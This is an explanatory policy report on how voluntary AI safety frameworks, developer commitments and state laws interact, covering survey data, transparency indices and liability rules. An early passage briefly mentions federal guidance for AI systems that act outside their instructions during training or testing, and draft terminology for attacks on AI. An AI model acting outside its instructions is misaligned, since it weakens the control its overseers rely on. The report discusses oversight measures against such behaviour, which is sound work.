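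NIST has also begun to address the shortage of tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Developers should find it harder to tune a model to a test they have not seen. But a model can perform well and still be dangerous, so performance grades alone would not make up for the shortage.

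The most recent documents focus on incidents and attacks. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling AI systems that act outside their instructions during training or testing. The next month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The planned follow-up includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which remain unsettled. A week after that announcement, NIST (2026) published draft terminology for attacks on AI and defences against them, intended as a common language for later standards.

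The new titles use "SI", for "super intelligence", because President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged.

NIST is revising the main framework too. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version includes outcomes on workforce diversity and the environmental impact of training. Companies that organised work around those outcomes may find them missing from the next version, so early work can stop counting for political reasons alone.

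### What the Stanford survey measured

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a rough idea of how far the framework has spread. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions and industries, but not in China. The report charts the percentage of organisations "influenced by AI regulations in responsible AI decision-making". Respondents could name more than one influence.

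| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding EU law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act, also binding | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI | Not offered | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not offered | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 17% | 12% |

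One in three is a high figure for a document that no one enforces, and it is more than half the figure for a law with large fines. The small difference between the figures for NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 means little, because even in a survey of 1,000 organisations, each would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. A company can also use both, as Workday does.

Neither one was an option in 2024, so it is unclear whether either is becoming more influential. Adding them may explain part of the fall in the bottom row, because a company influenced only by NIST would have had to choose "other" or "none" that year.

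The answers about the executive order give reason not to read too much into the word "influenced". The share of respondents who named a presidential order rose slightly in 2025, although President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order that January. Some respondents may have meant a newer order, and others may have been thinking of policies their companies wrote while the old one was in force.

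NIST can also influence a company without changing how much it spends on safety. A company that hired 20 people to test its models could truthfully say that NIST had influenced it, and so could one that rearranged its policy manual under NIST's four headings. Like the managers in the earlier experiment, the respondents could answer without committing any money.

The same survey did ask about money, staff and incidents:

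- **Budgets.** Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. Most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million.
- **Staff.** The share that gave primary responsibility for AI governance to a specialist AI role rose from 14% to 17%.
- **Policies.** The share with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%.
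- **Incidents.** In both years, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and fewer organisations rated their response as excellent.

Stanford HAI does not tie any of these results to the NIST framework. A useful study would compare organisations that adopted the framework with similar ones that did not, before and after adoption. Even then, the comparison could be biased, because careful companies may be more likely to adopt it. The incident figures are especially hard to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring will find incidents it used to miss.

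Comparing regions gives only weak evidence of the framework's effect. If the framework were driving improvement, the gains might be clearest in North America. Companies there rated the maturity of their responsible-AI practices at 2.2 out of 4 in 2025, up only 0.1 from 2024. Ratings rose by 0.3 in Europe and in Asia and the Pacific, and by 0.4 in Latin America. North American companies might have made their changes earlier, soon after NIST published the framework, but their 2024 rating was not unusually high.

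### How the leading developers' frameworks differ

Many leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, although they need no federal approval to release a model. Anthropic was first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The NIST framework covers a wide range of harms, including bias and loss of privacy. The developers concentrated on capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer tests for such a capability and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. OpenAI's first framework graded models from low to critical in four areas and allowed release only if a model scored medium or lower in every area once safeguards were in place.

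The developers therefore set some of the thresholds that NIST had left out, but a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A binding rule would apply to both companies, so neither would gain by relaxing first.

The developers also choose their own tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare their models. Stanford HAI checked which test results the developers of seven leading models had published. Nearly all reported scores on shared tests of capability. Most results on nine shared tests of safety and responsibility were missing, and only Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported scores on more than two. The gaps suggest that three years of voluntary guidance had not produced a common way to report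 safety results. They do not mean that developers ignored safety, since Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal tests.

### Which way the ideas travelled

Governments took the idea of linking safeguards to capabilities largely from companies and researchers. The research group now called METR promoted it in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September. In October, shortly before hosting the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The first of its nine processes was "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembled Anthropic's approach. The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, so it was both collecting their ideas and encouraging them to write more down.

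The influence then ran back to companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft.

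Four large companies are unlikely to have published their frameworks in the same month by chance. This is better evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced companies, at least in when they published, than any available for the NIST framework. Unlike NIST's framework, the Seoul commitments included a specific task and a deadline, so anyone could see who had missed it. Still, publishing a framework costs far less than the testing and security it promises, and the four companies may already have been doing some of that work.

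NIST's influence on the leading developers is easier to see in how they describe their work than in what they do. Microsoft organised its 2024 report on responsible AI around the NIST framework's four functions. That makes the report easier for customers to follow, but it does not show that the framework led Microsoft to do any additional testing.

The latest agreement again resembles existing company practice. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, adds in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) that the companies are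 to pay particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that an internal team must make sure the controls work. The developers' own frameworks already covered most of these risks.

The accord goes further than NIST's framework on independent checks, because companies promise to let in an outside auditor. NIST recommends assessments by outsiders or by internal experts who did not build the system, so a company can keep the whole process in-house. It is less clear what the accord's auditors will measure, since the companies plan to develop standards together. An auditor who can only check a company against its own limits can do little more than Coalfire could at Workday.

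Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball sees it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. This gives them a reason to take the joint standards seriously, because a law could build on them. They may also hope that visible self-regulation will make a stricter law seem unnecessary.

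### Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had kept an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration introduced in July 2023, covering areas such as safety testing, security and research. The paper broke the commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly.

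The average company scored just over half the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numerical values someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers could score only public information, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. High scores can overstate the effect of the commitments, since a company can earn points for describing a test that it would have run anyway. The study shows that many companies did not provide public evidence of keeping their promises, but without a comparison group of similar companies that made no commitments, it cannot show how much the promises changed their conduct.

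The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The researchers caused much of the 21-point rise by changing how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that developers disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators, equivalent to most of the rise. A direct request from researchers who were about to publish a ranking seems to have achieved more than general encouragement to be open.

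Changes in method also explain part of the fall. For 2025 the researchers added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If, for example, ten returning companies averaged 46 and three new ones averaged 20, the overall average would be 40, but the returning companies would have fallen by about 12 points instead of 18. Harder indicators could explain some of that 12-point drop.

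Even so, the index does not support the idea that voluntary documents steadily make developers more open. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, NIST published its generative AI profile and 16 companies made the Seoul commitments, but Stanford HAI still found major gaps in what developers disclosed about training data, computing resources and the effects of their models after release. Growing competition also gave developers commercial reasons to disclose less, and copyright lawsuits gave them a reason to be careful about describing their training data.

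### A common vocabulary or more paperwork?

On a favourable reading, NIST's framework makes later safety work cheaper. Before a company can test its AI systems, it has to know which ones it has, what they are for and who is responsible for them. If customers and suppliers use the same terms, they can reuse one another's questionnaires and records. Workday has already applied the framework's four functions to its own products, to tools it buys and, in *Putting Trust First*, to a guide to AI in the workplace. A legislator or an insurer could then ask for something that many companies already know how to provide.

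Critics of voluntary frameworks see the same activities as paperwork. A company can appoint a committee, write policies and document the risks it could not measure, then release the product as planned. The paperwork might do harm if it reassures customers or takes engineers away from testing. The survey results fit this view, because far more organisations had adopted policies by 2025 without reporting fewer incidents. But companies were also using AI more widely, which would increase the number of incidents even if each system had become safer.

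Each reading probably fits some companies. A firm that had never listed its AI systems will probably learn something from the mapping step. A leading developer with hundreds of safety researchers probably learns little from NIST's general advice, so the framework may have the least effect on the companies whose models pose the most serious risks.

The best way to tell safety work from paperwork would be to look at companies' decisions about releasing products. NIST expects users of the framework to develop explicit procedures for deciding whether to put a system into service. If those procedures work, they should sometimes lead a company to delay, change or cancel a product. Companies seldom publish such cases, but an external auditor under the September accord would be well placed to count them.

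## How do voluntary documents gain or lose legal force?

A voluntary document gains legal force when someone with power over a firm, such as a legislature, a court or a large customer, attaches consequences to following it. Firms that followed it early then usually benefit, though the benefit may be smaller than what they spent. They can also end up with nothing. In 2024 Colorado promised a legal defence to firms that followed a recognised AI risk framework, but it repealed the law in May 2026, before the main duties had begun.

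### Five routes to legal force

The longest record comes from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks. In 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to write it, and NIST published it in February 2014 for voluntary use by operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

A voluntary document gains legal force most directly when a government cites it in a law or order. In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use the Cybersecurity Framework. Agencies that had adopted it in 2014 had three years' practice, and the others had to catch up. A government can also adopt an idea without naming the document it came from. Congress did this for the FDA's change control plans in 2022, and EASA is doing it with learning assurance in NPA 2025-07.

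A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a firm from some liability if it follows a named practice. It leaves the document voluntary but rewards firms for using it. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses sued over a data breach a defence against the claim that they failed to take reasonable precautions, if their security programme reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another listed framework. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects firms only from punitive damages. These laws reward early work because a firm cannot set up the programme after the breach and then claim the defence. A 2021 federal law on health data makes this timing explicit by requiring regulators, when they set a penalty, to consider whether the firm had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months.

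Governments can also make following a voluntary document a condition of their contracts. The US Defense Department has for years required contractors that handle sensitive information to follow a separate NIST publication on security, which would not otherwise bind a private company. In November 2025, the department began requiring proof of compliance before awarding some contracts. Suppliers that already comply can bid immediately, but those still working toward compliance may lose contracts to them.

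Courts can treat a published framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A firm that followed it early has dated records to show a judge or jury, but they do not guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Records can also help the plaintiff if they show that a company wrote down a serious risk, as NIST recommends, and then did nothing about it.

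Insurers and customers can require voluntary measures without any law. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but according to Travelers it protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A security measure that officials only recommend can therefore decide whether a firm has insurance. Early adopters gain cover or sales, as Workday did with the AI framework, and they keep these gains even if no rule follows.

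### Adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and expected 50% to do so by 2020. Many firms therefore adopted it before the 2017 order and before any state offered a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's survey found a similar figure for the AI framework, 33%, although the two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups.

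In a 2016 survey of 338 US security and IT professionals for Tenable, a security company, most of the organisations that used the framework had adopted only some of the recommended controls. Half of the respondents considered the investment the framework required a barrier.

The government knows little about the framework's results. NIST published it in 2014 for 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the nine agencies responsible for those sectors. Only two had a method for finding out how many organisations used the framework, and two more had begun to develop one. Twelve organisations that used it told the auditors that their security had improved, but the agencies had not collected such information across whole sectors.

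No published study appears to have isolated the framework's effect on security spending or breaches. A simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead for the same reasons as with the AI framework, and because some firms adopt a framework only after a breach. The state laws allow a better comparison, between firms in Ohio and similar firms in neighbouring states before and after 2018. Even this would probably understate the effect of a safe harbour, since a company with customers in many states can be sued in most of them.

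### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. A firm accused of a violation had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework and took steps to find and correct violations (Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Companies that used such systems also had to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate this with a programme consistent with NIST's AI framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

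Observers had reason to doubt from the start that Colorado's AI Act would last. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal partly to extensive industry opposition and a lawsuit by xAI. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement while the court considered the case, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

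The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 2027 unless a court blocks it. It does not mention NIST or offer a defence based on any framework. Firms no longer have to run a risk management programme or assess the impact of their systems. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* concludes that many businesses had probably adopted procedures for the old law that they no longer need.

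Their documentation kept more of its value because developers must still tell customers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are. A firm that had worked through the mapping part of NIST's framework would already have most of this information.

Good records can also limit a developer's liability, because in discrimination cases the developer is responsible only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Suppose a developer documents and sells its applicant-ranking software only for warehouse jobs. If a hospital uses the software to choose nurses and unlawfully rejects older applicants, the developer has a strong argument that the hospital is to blame.

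### The Texas defence

Texas still rewards firms for using a NIST document, but only in narrow circumstances. Its AI law took effect in January 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bars courts from holding a firm liable for a violation it discovers through its own internal review, if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

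Firms can get the same protection without following a framework if they discover the violation by testing, by receiving a complaint or by following a state agency's guidelines. A company that tests its systems thoroughly therefore gains little from also following NIST. Testing is probably the better investment, because it can find faults that a review of documents would miss.

The penalties are also modest for a large company. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing. If the firm does not correct it, the fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected. If a firm sees a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 fine that only the framework defence would prevent, the defence is worth $2,000 a year, far less than one compliance officer's salary. It could be worth more if a violation continued, since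 the state can fine a firm up to $40,000 a day. But several of the bans, including the one on discrimination, apply only to intentional conduct, which few firms would expect to find in an internal review.

Because the Texas provision refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, a firm that followed the old version could lose its protection when NIST publishes a revision. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a listed cybersecurity framework changes, but the Texas provision includes no such period.

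### Laws for developers of the most capable models

California, New York and Illinois have made the formerly voluntary practice of publishing AI safety frameworks compulsory. Their laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

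These are largely the subjects that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had covered in their own frameworks by May 2024. The California legislature's findings describe publishing such frameworks as an established "industry best practice" among the major developers. The legislature made the practice compulsory because not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. In the earlier investment model, m is the chance that early work fits the eventual rule. It turned out to be high for companies that had organised their work around dangerous capabilities.

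Work based on NIST's framework carries less legal weight. The Governor of California (2025) summarises the state's law as requiring developers to describe how they have incorporated national and international standards and best practices. Developers do not have to adopt any particular standard, so a developer with years of NIST-based work will have more to describe but no legal advantage over a competitor that used something else.

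New York's law, which imposes duties similar to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new state office can write detailed rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

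This creates a risk for companies that promised a great deal when their frameworks were voluntary. Suppose one developer promised to test its models every three months and another promised to test them "regularly". If both test every five months, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Companies could respond by making their promises vaguer, but in both states they must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason. This should discourage the most obvious retreats.

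In both states a developer can also choose to make federal guidance binding on itself. State officials may designate a federal guidance document on reporting safety incidents if its standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that chooses to follow the document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, but if it fails to meet the document's standards, it breaks state law. Companies that already follow the federal guidance could avoid maintaining two reporting systems.

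Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties start only in January 2028. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), the frameworks must explain how a company complies with industry safety standards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports the same maximum fines as in New York. Developers preparing early for these audits need records of tests and decisions that an outsider can check, as well as a well-written policy.

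| Law | Status in December 2026 | Requirement or reward | Earlier work that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Repealed in May 2026 | Defence for firms following a recognised framework | None under this law |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts in January 2027 | Documentation for customers and notices to consumers | Records of intended uses, data and limitations |
| Texas, HB 149 | In force | Defence for violations found by internal review | Use of NIST's generative AI profile or an equivalent |
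| California, SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework that the developer must follow | Developers' own frameworks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to California | Developers' own frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | Similar to California, plus yearly audits | Frameworks and records that an auditor can check |

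Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws on frontier developers a national standard in practice, since those companies operate nationwide. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. But this standard may not be stable. President Trump has ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Global Relay, and Congress has not passed a national law to replace them.

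### When a government withdraws its signal

The FAA placed its roadmap within the national AI policy set out in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months after the roadmap came out. Aircraft makers still had to prove the same things, because the certification rules rest on aviation law. But they had less reason to trust the roadmap's timetable, and the agency appears to have missed several of its dates.

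The revocation ended a legal requirement that companies training AI models with more than 10^26 operations report their safety tests to the federal government. Eight months later, California adopted the same threshold. Developers that had kept up their testing and records could use them there, while those that had stopped after the revocation had to start again.

No study appears to have measured whether firms cut safety spending after the revocation, but their publications show little sign of a general retreat from safety work. The following month, four large developers published the safety frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit, though they had probably done most of the work before the revocation. In aviation, Collins and Joby were still discussing their assurance work in late 2025.

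Companies outside the AI industry also continued to write AI policies in 2025, even though the administration had told NIST to revise its framework that July. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, uses the Stanford survey to suggest one reason. The share of organisations reporting that responsible-AI policies had improved their business results rose by seven percentage points from 2024, and the share reporting greater customer trust rose by four. Firms that believe a policy helps them sell have a reason to keep it whatever the government does. But these figures reflect companies' opinions of their own policies, and the survey did not cover how they had reacted to the change in federal policy.

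In Colorado, some firms prepared for the law while others tried to change it. The second group did better, at least on compliance costs, because the state removed the most expensive duties before they took effect.

The investment model can show why an unstable signal should weaken early investment. Early work paid when its cost, c, was less than p × m × R, where p was the chance of a rule and R the cost of catching up. Let s be the chance that the government's current policy survives until the rule arrives. If it does not survive, early work does nothing for compliance, because either no rule follows or the new rule asks for something else. The condition becomes

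c < s × p × m × R

In the earlier example with a good fit, c was 10 and p × m × R was 14, so s must now be above 0.71. If the policy has a 10% chance of reversal each year, it has a 73% chance of surviving three years but only 66% of surviving four. At that rate, a firm should start early only if the rule is at most about three years away. EASA's rules have already taken much longer, so even a small yearly risk of reversal can matter a great deal.

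Private benefits make the decision less sensitive to politics. If the work also saves the firm 5 by preventing faults, s needs to be only about 0.36, and the firm could sensibly start nine years ahead. An unstable policy should therefore do the most harm to work that only a regulator would value, such as collecting evidence in one agency's preferred format.

### Can guidance bind firms without the procedure for a rule?

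A document can also gain practical force because firms feel they must follow it, even if no legislature, court or customer has acted. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them in detail. It can issue guidance without these steps because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone. Critics argue that if firms have no real choice but to follow the guidance, the agency has got around the law by making a rule without giving people the chance to object.

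The exemption covers a great deal of text. Parrillo (2018), in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, told a House committee that estimates for various agencies put the volume of guidance at 20, 40 or even 200 times that of their regulations. He said his interviews suggested that the pressure on firms to follow guidance is mainly structural rather than a result of officials' intentions, so telling officials not to coerce anyone would achieve little. If agencies were barred from issuing guidance that they knew firms would feel obliged to follow, many could issue none.

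This is a good answer to the charge that officials act in bad faith, but it only partly answers the complaint about procedure. A device maker that is afraid to depart from a draft has lost its chance to object to a rule, whatever the official who wrote it intended. Parrillo nearly concedes this for one kind of case. He considers it the classic situation for a formal rule when officials refuse to consider exceptions because they are convinced the guidance is right.

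His stronger argument is that if agencies had to use the full procedure every time, they might say nothing and decide each case separately, because formal rulemaking is slow and expensive. Firms would then learn what an agency wanted only after they had paid for a study or faced an accusation. A drug company executive told him that he would prefer to know what the FDA was thinking "rather than wait twenty years" for a rule. The FAA's account of machine learning supports this argument, since the agency found that uncertainty about acceptable methods was keeping products off the market.

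People whom a regulation protects can have the opposite problem. If an agency uses guidance to relax its requirements, firms will happily follow it, and patients or passengers may have had no say. Parrillo notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., lets them challenge guidance that an agency applies too rigidly. The FDA's 2026 decision to exempt more software that advises doctors could raise the same concern.

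The objection is weak against NIST's AI framework itself, because NIST does not approve or inspect anything. It is stronger when a statute refers to the framework. Under the Texas provision, NIST staff can change what a company must do to qualify for a defence under state law, without a vote in Texas or a formal rulemaking. The effect is limited while the reference only offers firms an extra defence. If a state required firms to follow the latest version, a federal agency with no regulatory power would in effect be writing binding state law.
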